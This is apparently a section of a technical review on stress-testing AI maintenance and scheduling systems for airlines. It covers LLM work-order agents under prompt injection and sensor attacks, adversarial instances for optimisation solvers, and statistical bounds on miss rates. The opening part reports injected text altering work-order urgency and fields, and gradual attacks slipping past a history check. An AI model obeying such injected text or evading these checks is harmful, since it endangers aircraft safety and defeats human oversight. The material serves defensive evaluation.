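The researchers then ran the whole process with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open language model, on 300 queries per condition. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The source check, which they modelled on an existing security tool, tests whether a value in the work order came from retrieved text.

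| Protection | Text changes urgency | Sensor data change urgency | Both attacks together | Text changes another field | Normal decisions sent to a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt only | 29% | 54% | 67% | 18% | Not possible |
| Source check | 29% | 54% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| History check | 26% | 8% | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Urgency check | 0% | 88% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| History and urgency checks | 0% | 12% | 12% | 16% | 8% |
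| All three checks | 0% | 12% | 12% | 0% | 8% |

The zero success rates for text attacks against the urgency check are weaker evidence than they look, because the study counts an attack as successful when the decision departs from the rule, and the check rejects every such decision. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is true by construction. It shows only that the software worked as designed, with no malformed answer in 8,400 calls.

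Used alone, the urgency check made sensor attacks more successful. The false readings made healthy engines look close to failure, and in 102 of the 300 cases the language model recommended an inspection instead of immediate maintenance. The check enforces agreement with the prediction even when the prediction is wrong, so it rejected those recommendations for not matching the false interval, and the language model then ordered the unneeded work.

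The language models followed the rule poorly even without an attack. Across five open models, the first answer was wrong on 41% to 65% of normal queries, mostly because the model chose an inspection where the rule required something more definite. One correction fixed every case. A short program can apply the rule exactly, so it is unclear why a language model should decide urgency at all. Arunkumar and colleagues answer that the language model is still needed to interpret procedures and fill in the rest of the work order. That is a reason to let it complete the other fields, but the program could still set the urgency.

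### What gets past the checks

The history check compares each estimate with earlier accepted ones, so an attacker who works gradually also shifts the baseline. Over full engine records, a persistent attacker caused false alarms in 63.8% of windows from healthy engines, compared with 100% under a fixed range. Resetting the baseline at an inspection every 25 cycles lowered the rate to 48.0%, but resetting it every 50 cycles gave 65.5%. These are upper limits because the simulated attacker had more control over the estimates than a real one probably would.

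The same attacker hid failures at a rate of 22.1%, with or without the check. The rate was limited only because this particular maintenance model's estimates were hard to raise. Altered readings could typically lower an estimate by 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. The results are therefore more informative about false alarms than about missed failures, which are the greater danger on an aircraft. Other engine models' estimates may be easier to raise, since the universal perturbations described earlier raised most predictions.

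A drifting sensor can get past the history check too. In the earlier example of downward drift, the prediction fell by 0.5 cycles per flight instead of 1, and the removal alarm never sounded. Compared with 30 flights of history, each new estimate would be only about 8 cycles too high, well within the tolerance. The urgency rule would do better. When the engine fails, the estimate is 35 cycles and the interval is about 7 to 63, so the rule requires at least an inspection.

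Repairs cause the opposite problem because the history check would treat a large gain in remaining life as suspicious, even when a repair made it real. Rejected estimates do not enter the history, so the engine's later estimates could keep going to a planner until someone reset the record. C-MAPSS contains no repairs, so the FD001 and FD004 results do not include this extra work.

The checks also do little to protect part numbers, technician certificates and service dates. With the checks, text attacks on these fields succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 18% with the defensive prompt alone. Adding the source check reduced this to zero but sent 24% of attacked cases to a planner. Arunkumar and colleagues protect urgency first because they estimate that other errors cost $100 to $2,000 and that staff can correct them at the next visit. This reasoning is weaker for aircraft, where a wrong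 part could fly for weeks before the next visit.

The evidence comes mostly from simulation. The one real data set covers an air-production unit on the Porto metro and contains only two failures. On this data, the history check reduced possible false alarms from 99.8% to 10.4% and hidden failures from 50.0% to 18.3%, but it sent 7.5% of normal windows to a planner. The 5% guarantee could not apply here because it requires at least 19 complete trajectories. The researchers also generated the manual passages and the misleading text from templates. They tested only language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so text attacks may succeed at quite different rates on the much larger models a supplier might use.

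### Tests on maintenance records and manuals

Other recent studies use real aviation text, but most don't go as far as producing work orders. Kumar, Farahat and Gupta (2026), in *Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs*, asked language models to predict the repair from a description of the problem, using logbooks from the University of North Dakota's training aircraft. They scored each answer by how closely its wording or meaning matched the recorded action. In one log entry, a rocker arm and push rod were damaged, and the mechanic "removed and replaced" both. The answer "removed and cleaned rocker arm and push rod" would share seven of the eight words but leave damaged parts in the engine.

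Kumar and colleagues also dropped 736 problems for which the logs recorded 2 to 19 different actions. This simplified scoring but removed the cases in which a language model has to choose between plausible repairs.

Test scores also depend on which record the model reads. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers to identify the assembly that the workshop replaced, using 5,792 repairs of a cockpit display unit from GE Aerospace. Each repair had a customer's complaint, a technician's diagnosis and a note of the completed work. The score (macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 across these records. Just switching from the complaint to the diagnosis changed the score by 0.46. If an airline wants an agent to order parts before the unit reaches the workshop, it should test the agent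 on complaints only, because the other two records do not exist yet.

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2025) limits the language model to ranking the titles of manual tasks. The model never reads or writes the procedures, and the technician opens the chosen task in the certified manual. Keeping the procedure text away from the model should also protect it from instructions hidden there, although Jo did not test this. On 49,643 artificial queries about Boeing 737 manuals, one of the better models put the right task first 79% of the time and in the top five 92% of the time. Ten licensed technicians found the right task among the top ten results in 179 of 197 searches.

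A technician can reject a wrong first result, such as "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal" instead of "Brake Valve Removal", but an agent that always used the first result would start from the wrong task about one time in five. Jo's technicians knew the correct title before they searched, so the study did not test whether a plausible wrong task would mislead them.

Language models score lower on harder questions about aircraft maintenance. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on civil aviation maintenance, and the best model answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and scored 58 out of 100 on tracing the causes of 50 real faults. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Some newer assistants have had very little testing. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) demonstrates a system that lists the tools for each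 procedure, on only eight queries.

A system can also pass uncertain cases to a person. *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista, 2026) used a conventional text classifier to assign system codes to 4,430 defect reports from the US aviation regulator. The classifier's first choice was right 50.9% of the time. It could instead give a set of possible codes, which contained the right one 91.9% of the time, or refer the report to a person. It performed worse at stations that were not in the training data.

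Outside aviation, *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on choosing the right maintenance action after an alarm on industrial equipment. This task is closer to an agent's decision, but the questions are multiple-choice, whereas an agent has to fill in a whole work order.

### What to count

A test of the whole process should compare the work order the system issues with the work the engine needs, checking the part, the technician and the date as well as the urgency. In a simulator, the tester knows the engine's true remaining life. With real records, the tester can use the workshop's later findings instead, as long as the system never has access to them.

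Testers should count missed failures and false alarms separately, both with and without an attack. They should count missed failures per engine rather than per window, because one work order is enough to save an engine if it comes in time. Unneeded inspections and overhauls should count as false alarms. Without the decision rule in its prompt, Qwen3-14B recommended an overhaul for all 300 normal queries. ConfGuard's scoring did not treat these overhauls as harmful, so the unprotected model appeared completely resistant to sensor attacks even though it was ignoring the prediction.

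Putting a price on each error shows when a defence replaces one kind of error with another. Arunkumar and colleagues assume $50,000 for a missed failure, $200 for unneeded maintenance and $45 for half an hour of a planner's time. Under the combined attack, their two checks cut the average cost per decision from $587 to $55. But when an attacker subtly made failing engines look healthier, letting the language model correct its answer raised the cost from $205 to $840, because some cautious answers became "no action". An airline would need to use its own prices, and a missed engine failure could cost far more than $50,000.

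Testers should also measure planners' workload under attack. Suppose an airline makes 600 engine decisions a day and each referral takes a planner half an hour. At ConfGuard's normal referral rate of 2.7%, planners would spend about 8 hours a day on referrals. At the 8% rate in the language-model test, they would spend 24 hours. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could force 96.1% of decisions to a planner, which would take 288 hours a day. Planners could not review that many cases properly, so the test should continue until the queue is full and record which engines fly while awaiting review.

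## How are scheduling systems stressed?

Testers stress a scheduling system by changing the problem it must solve, for example by moving a deadline or closing an airport, and looking for changes that lead to a bad schedule. Deciding what counts as bad is difficult because the best possible schedule may change too. The experiments below use academic puzzles, computing jobs and network traffic, so their methods apply to airlines better than their numerical results do.

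### A small aircraft-assignment problem

Suppose an airline has three aircraft and three routes to fly before the next night at a hangar. Each aircraft has some flight hours left before an inspection is due. The table shows the cost of assigning each aircraft to each route, in thousands of dollars.

| | Route 1 (10 hours) | Route 2 (18 hours) | Route 3 (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A (12 hours left) | 31 | 25 | 40 |
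| Aircraft B (30 hours left) | 32 | 38 | 36 |
| Aircraft C (40 hours left) | 35 | 33 | 49 |

Let x(a, r) be 1 if aircraft a flies route r, and 0 if it does not. With c for the cost of a pairing, t for a route's flight hours and h for an aircraft's remaining hours, the solver has to

minimise Σ c(a, r) · x(a, r)

while obeying three constraints:

- every route has exactly one aircraft
- every aircraft flies at most one route
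- t(r) · x(a, r) ≤ h(a), so no aircraft flies past its inspection deadline

Aircraft A can legally fly only Route 1, which leaves two legal schedules. Sending B on Route 3 and C on Route 2 costs 31 + 36 + 33 = 100. Swapping B and C costs 31 + 38 + 49 = 118.

A computer can solve this version quickly, even for hundreds of aircraft. Real tail assignment is harder because the solver usually also has to build the routes from individual flights. No known method is fast on every large problem of that kind, so some solvers stop at a time limit and return the best schedule found so far. Others use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives a decent schedule quickly. Researchers have also trained neural networks to produce solutions directly.

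### Illegal, costly and fragile schedules

An illegal schedule breaks a rule. A solver that ignored the deadlines would send A on Route 2, B on Route 3 and C on Route 1, because that costs only 96, but aircraft A would then fly six hours past its limit. A schedule can also be legal but needlessly costly, like the one at 118.

A fragile schedule is legal and cheap but collapses after a small delay. Suppose Route 1 consists of six flights, and each of the five stops between them has *s* minutes to spare. A delay of *d* minutes on one flight becomes

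max(0, *d* − *s*)

on the next. If each stop has 5 minutes to spare, a delay of 45 minutes on the first flight shrinks to 20 by the last. If the hangar can wait only 15 minutes, aircraft A misses its inspection. It has two flight hours left, so the airline must find another aircraft for most of the next day. Any first delay above 5 × 5 + 15 = 40 minutes would have this effect. With 15 minutes to spare at each stop, the limit would be 90 minutes.

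### Why a higher cost proves nothing by itself

Altering a scheduling problem can change its correct answer, whereas altering a sensor reading leaves the correct prediction unchanged. If aircraft A had 9 hours left instead of 12, it could not fly any of the routes, and no legal schedule would exist. An equal change in the other direction, to 15 hours, would leave the best schedule unchanged.

A higher cost after a change may just mean that the best possible schedule became more expensive. If that schedule originally cost 100 and every pairing now costs 10% more, even a perfect solver will return a schedule that costs 110.

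An image becomes meaningless if a tester alters it too much, but Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a heavily altered optimisation problem remains valid. In scheduling, the perturbation budget, which is the limit on how much a tester may change a problem, therefore controls how far the test departs from familiar problems, not how noticeable the change is. For an airline, a small budget would keep the test to ordinary busy days, while a larger one would allow a day with half the fleet grounded.

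### Changes with a known answer

Geisler and colleagues deal with the moving optimum by making only changes whose effect on the correct answer they can calculate. One of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Suppose the tester knows the shortest tour and adds a new city, Z, between two neighbouring cities on it, P and Q. The detour adds

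distance(P, Z) + distance(Z, Q) − distance(P, Q).

Suppose a city Z is added to a problem whose shortest tour is known, and the detour through Z is shortest between P and Q, which are neighbors on that tour. The new shortest tour is then the old one with Z inserted between P and Q, because removing Z from any new tour leaves a tour of the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old optimum, and putting Z back adds at least the smallest detour. If the old optimum is 100 km and the smallest detour is 6 km, the new optimum is 106 km, so a solver that returns a 112 km tour is off by 6 km.

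The same idea works for the aircraft. A tester can add a fourth aircraft with 8 hours left and a fourth route that takes 7 hours and costs 30 with that aircraft. All four aircraft now have to fly, and the new one can legally fly only the new route, so the optimum must be exactly 130.

Geisler and colleagues also tested satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list. This is similar to deciding whether any legal roster exists. If the testers know one choice that works, they can change the conditions in any way that keeps them all met by that choice. If no choice works, deleting alternatives from a condition cannot create one, provided at least one alternative remains.

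The attacks were effective against NeuroSAT, a neural network trained on such problems. Changing 5% of the alternatives within the conditions reduced its accuracy on solvable problems to below 20%. Changing 0.2% made it miss more than half of them, while random changes had almost no effect. The attacks were less effective on unsolvable problems, where deleting alternatives caused errors in about 30% of cases.

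Adding five cities to a 20-city travelling-salesman problem pushed the tours produced by a neural network called ConvTSP more than 2% above the optimum. A simple insertion rule is 2.3% above the optimum on unaltered problems, so the attack removed most of the network's advantage. Further training on altered problems raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 54.0% and its ordinary test accuracy from 89.1% to 89.6%. Geisler and colleagues argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy here, because every altered problem comes with a provably correct answer. These tests used small problems and early research networks, so the results are weak evidence of how a current commercial product would perform.

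### Changes that cannot worsen the optimum

Often nobody knows the optimum of a large schedule. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, therefore use changes that can only make the problem easier or leave it as it was. Their method, ROCO, either removes a constraint or lowers a cost. The old best schedule remains legal and costs no more than before, so

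new optimum ≤ old optimum.

Suppose the cheapest valid schedule costs 100, and after the tester removes a constraint, the solver returns a schedule that costs 118. Removing a constraint cannot raise the minimum cost, so the solver's schedule costs at least 18 too much. In the small problem, removing aircraft A's deadline lowers the minimum cost to 96, so the true excess is 22, but the tester can prove that the solver has failed without knowing either number.

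The method still works when the old optimum is unknown. If the solver returned 105 before removing the deadline and 118 after, the schedule at 105 is still available, so the new answer is at least 13 above the new optimum. The test can miss errors, though. If the solver returned 99 after the deadline was removed, the result would look like an improvement even though it was 3 above the new optimum.

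Lu and colleagues treated each solver as a black box and trained a program by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to choose the most damaging changes. The table shows some of its results. In the coverage problem, the solver chooses groups of items to collect as much value as possible without taking too many unwanted ones.

| Problem | Allowed change | Solver | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
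| 50 computing jobs | Remove rules about their order | Tetris (heuristic) | Finishes 14% later |
| 50 computing jobs | Remove rules about their order | Shortest Job First (heuristic) | Finishes 1.4% later |
| 20-city tour | Halve some distances | Nearest Neighbour (heuristic) | Tour 13% longer |
| 20-city tour | Halve some distances | MatNet (learned) | Tour 0.6% longer |
| 20-city tour | Halve some distances | LKH3 (heuristic) | Tour 0.1% longer |
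| Coverage with a limit | Add valuable items to groups | Gurobi, stopped after 1 second | 24% less value |
| Coverage with a limit | Add valuable items to groups | Greedy Average (heuristic) | 5% less value |

A solver whose performance drops by a large percentage under attack can still outperform one that drops less. Tetris lost far more than Shortest Job First, but its schedules under attack still finished earlier than Shortest Job First's schedules without an attack.

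The Gurobi result comes from the smallest of three sets of coverage problems, with ten test problems in each. On the larger sets, with time limits of 2 and 5 seconds, the loss was about 12%. Without a time limit, Gurobi took much longer to solve the attacked problems. The weakness therefore matters most when planners need an answer quickly, such as after a storm.

An airline could apply the same test to a copy of its data by extending a deadline, adding a spare aircraft or making a route cheaper. If the new schedule is worse, the fault is in the solver. Starting the solver from its previous schedule should prevent this failure, because it can return that schedule if it finds nothing better.

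### Learned solvers with several goals

Airlines usually want more than the lowest cost, and a cheap schedule may leave little room for delays. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks that offer a range of compromises between two or three goals. They used a gradient attack that targets one balance between the goals at a time.

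This attack can change the optimum. It lowered the scores of conventional solvers as well as neural ones, so some of the drop came from the problems becoming harder. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the gap between each network and a conventional solver on the same problems. Under attack, a network called EMNH scored 4.32% below the conventional solver on vehicle routing with 100 customers, and another, PMOCO, scored 7.09% below it on packing problems with 100 items. They found that their attack was stronger than ROCO's in most cases, but it was also less constrained, because ROCO is only allowed to make problems easier.

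Their defence is adversarial training that gives extra attention to the balances the networks handle badly. On vehicle routing problems with 100 clustered customers, the training moved the network WE-CA from 0.93% below the conventional solver to 2.23% above it. WE-CA took 44 seconds, while the conventional solver took four hours. This shows that the training helps with unfamiliar problems, but the test did not include newly attacked ones, so an attacker who searched again might still find new weaknesses.

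### Attacks on conventional solvers

Conventional heuristics can fail just as badly. In *Comparing Task Graph Scheduling Algorithms* (Coleman and Krishnamachari, 2024), 15 heuristics assign computing tasks to machines. The search begins with one problem, makes random changes to it, and mostly keeps those that increase

finishing time with heuristic A ÷ finishing time with heuristic B.

Comparing two solvers on the same problem also avoids having to find the optimum each time the problem changes. If solver B's schedule takes half as long as solver A's, the best possible schedule takes at most half as long as A's. Coleman and Krishnamachari's search found a problem for each of 15 heuristics on which its schedule took at least twice as long as that of another heuristic. For 10 of them, it found a problem on which the schedule took at least five times as long. Many of these heuristics had performed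 similarly on 16 ordinary data sets. The differences also appeared when the search was limited to problems that resembled real applications.

The nearest example to a test of a production system comes from Microsoft's computer network. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) studies a heuristic that sends small traffic flows along their shortest paths and then optimises the rest. In one example, a small flow of 50 units takes the shortest path, which crosses two links, and leaves too little room on each link for a separate flow of 100 units. The network carries 150 units in total, but could carry 250 if the small flow took a longer path. An airline scheduler that fixed its easy flights first could make the same kind of mistake.

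Their tool, MetaOpt, searches for the input with the largest performance gap between the heuristic and the optimum. On a large network map, it found traffic for which the heuristic lost 33.9% of the network's capacity. The loss shrank by less than one percentage point when the search was limited to realistic traffic patterns, so the failure did not depend on unrealistic inputs. Namyar and colleagues used this result to stop the heuristic from sending small flows along very long shortest paths, which reduced the gap by a factor of 12.5.

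MetaOpt needs a mathematical description of the heuristic, which an airline may not have for a product it bought. According to *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025), most tools of this kind have the same requirement. The paper's experiments generated difficult inputs for the original heuristic and reused them for every later version. Reusing inputs saves time but may miss weaknesses that a new version introduces, so an airline should search for difficult inputs again after a solver update.

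Language models can also help find difficult problems. In *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs that generate problems, and researchers simplify the best ones by hand. One target was Best Fit, a rule that puts each new item into the fullest container with room for it.

Their example can be restated as a hangar scheduling problem. Suppose each shift lasts 420 minutes, and there are six jobs of 70 minutes and seven of 60. Two shifts are enough, because the six long jobs fill one exactly and the seven short jobs fill the other. If the jobs arrive in random order, Best Fit mixes them and needs a third shift in all but about one order in 215. Larger versions of the problem led Nikoleit and colleagues to prove that Best Fit can need 1.5 times the optimal number of containers on average, where the previous best proof gave 1.3.

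*Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) describes a search for problems that take a long time to solve. One task was to schedule ten jobs on five machines with IBM's CP Optimizer, a commercial solver. A typical random problem took 0.13 seconds, and the hardest of 100,000 random problems took 4.5 seconds. The search used half as many trials in each run and found a problem that took 238.6 seconds. A second solver, CP-SAT, found a legal schedule for that problem but could not prove within 600 seconds that the schedule was optimal.

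The experiment measures solving time, not the quality of the schedule, but a recovery tool that takes four minutes instead of a fraction of a second may run into its time limit. The result is also a reason for caution about tests on problems that researchers generate themselves, such as the 60 that Urquhart, Rahimi and Tingas used for their maintenance scheduler, because ordinary random problems may be far easier than the worst ones of the same size.

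Some of the problems were difficult because of chance or the particular solver used. One travelling-salesman problem took 9.97 seconds with the random settings used during the search, but only 1.31 seconds with new ones. CP-SAT took 18.2 seconds to solve a smaller machine-scheduling problem, while CP Optimizer took 0.33 seconds. A tester should therefore repeat each failure with new random settings before reporting it, and should run the search on the solver the airline uses.

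Learned solvers do not look uniquely fragile. In Lu and colleagues' tests, MatNet's performance dropped much less than Nearest Neighbour's, though more than LKH3's. Exact solvers have the advantage that they can report a proven limit on their error. If an exact solver returns a schedule that costs 118 and has proved that no schedule costs less than 96, the planner knows that the result is at most 22 above the minimum. A heuristic or neural network generally provides no such limit.

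### Wrong dates, old locations and short repair times

A solver can also find the perfect schedule for the wrong data. To measure the damage, the tester keeps a correct copy of the data and calculates

loss = true cost of the schedule made from wrong data − true cost of the best schedule.

This works only if the schedule is legal under the correct data. Otherwise, the tester should record the violation, such as the number of hours past an inspection deadline.

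If somebody enters aircraft A's 12 remaining hours as 21, the solver treats the illegal schedule at 96 as legal and chooses it because it seems to save 4. If the entry were 9, the solver would find no legal schedule and staff would look for the reason. Planners are therefore more likely to notice an error that tightens a limit than one that loosens it. Most due-date errors have no effect. In the small problem, B and C can already fly any route, so adding hours to their records changes nothing. A tester can find the records that affect the schedule by raising each aircraft's remaining hours in turn and solving the problem again.

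Recorded crew locations go out of date when changes arrive faster than staff can enter them, as happened at Southwest in December 2022. If 60 changes arrive each hour and staff can process 40, 120 will be waiting after six hours, and a new change will wait three hours. The tester can give the solver locations that are 30 minutes, one hour and then three hours old, and count the flights whose assigned crew is somewhere else. The solver's running time adds to the delay because crews keep moving while it runs.

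Small overruns in repair time can add up to a late departure. Suppose three aircraft use the same hangar bay one after another, each repair should take five hours, and each aircraft has two hours to spare before its next flight. If only one repair takes six hours, every aircraft still leaves on time, but if all three do, the third aircraft is ready three hours later than planned and misses its departure. A test that added an hour to only one repair would miss this failure, so testing should include changes to several repair times at once.

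### What does an independent legality check catch?

An independent legality check can catch a programming error in the solver, a missing rule or an illegal change that a planner made by hand. It is especially useful with a learned scheduler, whose training may not guarantee that it obeys every rule. But it misses errors in any record it shares with the solver, such as the mistyped 140 hours in the earlier example. The table applies two versions of the check to the small problem.

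| Fault | Resulting schedule | Check using the same records | Check using separate, correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver ignores inspection deadlines | A flies Route 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| A's 12 hours entered as 21 | A flies Route 2 | Passes | Rejects |
| Crew's recorded location is out of date | A flight has no crew | Passes | Rejects |
| Solver stops too early | Legal, but costs 118 | Passes | Passes |
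| Stops have only 5 minutes to spare | Legal, but a 45-minute delay causes a missed inspection | Passes | Passes |

Separate records could come from the signed maintenance log and the hours flown since the last inspection, but they are useful only if the airline does not copy them from the same database. A tester can check this by entering a wrong date in a test system's shared database and seeing whether the legality check still passes the schedule.

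Testing for the problems in the last two rows requires other tools. A second solver or a ROCO-style change can reveal needless cost, and simulated delays can reveal fragility.

### Testing an extreme day

In a disruption test, the tester takes a planned schedule, closes an airport or removes some crews, and runs the recovery software. The number of cancelled flights is a poor score by itself, because even a perfect recovery would cancel many flights in a severe storm. The tester can instead compare the result with the best plan possible given full knowledge of the day's events. If the software cancels 40 flights and the best plan cancels 30, at most 10 cancellations were avoidable. Some of those 10 may have been avoidable only with advance knowledge of how long the storm would last.

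Testers can also loosen a constraint and check whether the software's plan gets worse. For example, a tester might repeat the same day with an extra reserve crew, or with the airport reopening an hour earlier. Every recovery plan that was possible before is still possible, so the best result cannot get worse. If the software now cancels more flights, the tester has found a failure without having to work out the best plan.

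The test also has to include problems that happen together. Suppose an airline has one reserve crew for three scheduled crews, and each scheduled crew has a 10% chance of running out of duty time on a given day. If these events are independent, the airline needs more than one reserve crew on 2.8% of days. If storms cause all three crews to run out on the same days, it needs more than one on 10% of days. A simulation that draws each crew's delays separately would greatly underestimate how often the airline runs short of reserve crews.

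A tester can search for the smallest disruption that causes a serious failure, instead of choosing a few dramatic scenarios. For aircraft A, that was a first delay of just over 40 minutes with the tight schedule and just over 90 with the looser one. The airline can then use its own delay records to decide whether the looser schedule is worth its extra cost. Suppose it costs $4,000 more per day and a missed inspection costs $60,000. If delays exceed 40 minutes on 10% of days and 90 minutes on 2%, the looser schedule prevents a missed inspection on 8% of days. That saves an average of 0.08 × $60,000 = $4,800 per day, which is $800 more than the added cost.

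None of the experiments described here tested an airline's production scheduler or replayed an airline's worst days. Microsoft's traffic heuristic is the closest case, but an airline scheduler must also find rested pilots, which a computer network doesn't need. An airline with records from a major disruption could run the first such test on a copy of its own system. It would need the crew and aircraft locations its planners had at each moment, not the versions corrected later.

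## How much can a few recorded failures prove?

A few recorded failures can prove that a maintenance model has a weakness, but not that it rarely misses a failing part. If a model catches all 14 failures in an airline's records, its true miss rate could still be as high as 19%.

### Why confirmed failures are scarce

Airlines replace critical components early, before they fail. *Using Federated Machine Learning in Predictive Maintenance of Jet Engines* (2025) explains why by comparing a cockpit light, which an airline can let burn out, with a high-pressure compressor, whose failure in flight could be disastrous. Nobody then learns when the replaced part would have failed, as de Pater and Mitici (2023) point out in *Developing health indicators and RUL prognostics for systems with few failure instances*. Their own model learns mostly from flights without failure labels, and its root mean squared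 error was only 2.67 flights. But they could calculate that error only because they used simulated engines with known failure times.

Serious failures are rare even in large sets of flight data. Burnaev (2019), in *Rare Failure Prediction via Event Matching for Aerospace Applications*, studied 34,777 flights by 32 aircraft. Engines shut down unexpectedly on five of those flights, involving four aircraft. Five shutdowns were too few for software to select the warning signs automatically, so Burnaev picked the measurements by hand, based on how well they predicted the shutdowns. The same five shutdowns therefore cannot independently test alarms based on those measurements.

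Many removals also end without a confirmed cause. If a workshop cannot reproduce the reported problem, it records "no fault found". *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reports that most avionics engineers estimated this happens 30% to 50% of the time. Possible reasons include loose connectors, incomplete workshop tests and pressure to return units quickly. *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* (Pelham, 2020) reports estimates of 7% to 20% of maintenance work orders, depending on the method. The two ranges measure different things, so an airline would need to measure its own rate.

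A unit with no fault found may be healthy, or it may have a fault that the workshop missed. Pelham notes that a unit with a missed fault goes back into service. A tester who treats all these units as healthy will leave some real failures out of the test.

Records from different fleets are also hard to combine, because one fleet may record an event as a "failure" and another may record it as a "removal". Bordush writes in *Maintenance, Engineering, and Operational Decision-Making Metrics* that large organisations tend to develop separate measures and terms for each fleet.

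### Fourteen valve failures in five years

Suppose an airline has 60 aircraft of one type, and its workshop has confirmed 14 failures of the same kind of valve in five years. The airline kept all 14 out of the model's training data. When it tests the model on them, the model gives a timely alarm every time.

Let q be the true miss rate, the share of all such failures that the model would miss. If the failures are independent, the probability of catching all n of them is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

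(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test on 14 failures produces no misses, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 19%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no misses would be less than 5%. A quick approximation for n failures is 3/n, or about 21% here.

If the model misses some failures, the bound is the miss rate at which the probability of seeing that few misses, or fewer, is 5%. For two misses in 14, the equation is

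(1 − q)^14 + 14q(1 − q)^13 + 91q²(1 − q)^12 = 0.05

and the answer is about 39%. A spreadsheet can find it as the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 12 (the misses plus one, and the catches). *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses the same method to check changes to a language-model grader, notes that the beta distribution is only a way to compute the bound and does not represent a prior belief.

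| Failures tested | Misses | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Time for this fleet to record them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 19% | 5 years |
| 14 | 1 | 30% | 5 years |
| 14 | 2 | 39% | 5 years |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 21 years |
| 299 | 0 | 1% | 107 years |

Statisticians call these Clopper-Pearson bounds. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compares them with a more general formula, Hoeffding's, which adds √(ln 20 / 2n) to the observed miss rate. With no misses in 14, Hoeffding's formula gives an upper bound of 33%, so the exact calculation is worth using when failures are few.

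Before it sees any results, the airline should also decide how many failures to test. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the zero-miss bound for software that detects AI-written text, warns that a test whose length depends on its results needs a different method. It also warns against reading the bound as a probability. The result does not mean there is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 19%.

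The bound assumes that the 14 recorded failures are typical of future ones. This is doubtful if mechanics replace slowly wearing valves before they fail, because the recorded failures may then be mostly sudden ones. Unconfirmed cases add more uncertainty. Suppose the workshop found no fault in six other valves, and the model gave no alarm for any of them. If all six were in fact failing, the model missed 6 of 20 failures, not 0 of 14.

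### Why altered copies do not count as new failures

A tester can make 1,000 altered copies of each of the 14 failure records by adding noise, drift or adversarial changes. The 14,000 copies are not independent, because they all come from the same 14 failures. Even if the model caught the failure in every copy, the formula's upper bound of 0.02% on the miss rate would not be justified.

Suppose the model detects leaking valves but never sticking ones, and sticking causes 10% of failures. The chance that none of the 14 recorded failures involved sticking is 0.9^14, or 23%. If none did, all 14,000 copies show leaks, and the model can pass every test despite missing one failure in ten. More copies would measure more precisely how well the model handles altered versions of the recorded leaks, but the bound on the fleet's miss rate would stay at 19%.

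Researchers have the same problem when they test language models. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) generated two responses from each question template. Because the two responses were not independent, it also reported results that counted each template once.

Overlapping windows can inflate the count even if nobody alters the data. One component's record of 200 flights contains 171 windows of 30 consecutive flights, and each window shares 29 flights with the next. The tester should count by trajectory (the component's whole record) and check once per failure whether the alarm came in time.

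With 100 warning flights before each failure, as in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, the 14 valve failures would produce 1,400 warning flights. A tester who treated those flights as independent would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.2% instead of 19%. In a more extreme example from rail, *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) uses 606,424 samples from the Porto metro that cover only three failures. Even if a model caught all three, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 63%.

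Failures on the same aircraft may also be related. One aircraft in Burnaev's data had two of the five engine shutdowns. If a model caught all five in an independent test, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 45%, but counting the four aircraft instead of the five shutdowns would raise it to 53%. The general method Burnaev describes holds out one whole aircraft at a time, so related flights don't appear in both the training and test data.

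### Many healthy flights, many false alarms

Healthy flights are plentiful. If each of the 60 aircraft makes 1,500 flights a year, the fleet makes 450,000 in five years. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per flight would produce about 450 false alarms in that time, or 90 a year. Even if the model also gave one correct alarm for each of the 14 failures, only 3% of its alarms would be correct. To have no more false alarms than real failures, the model would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%, or one in 32,000 flights.

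It takes 2,995 independent flights without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. This fleet makes that many flights in 12 days, but they would all come from the same 60 aircraft in a single season, about 50 flights from each. A hot summer or a new batch of sensors could later raise the rate above anything seen in the test. A longer test that covers all seasons would be more convincing. The tester should also report how many aircraft, as well as how many flights, had false alarms. If a single faulty sensor caused 300 of the 450 false alarms, replacing it might solve most of the problem.

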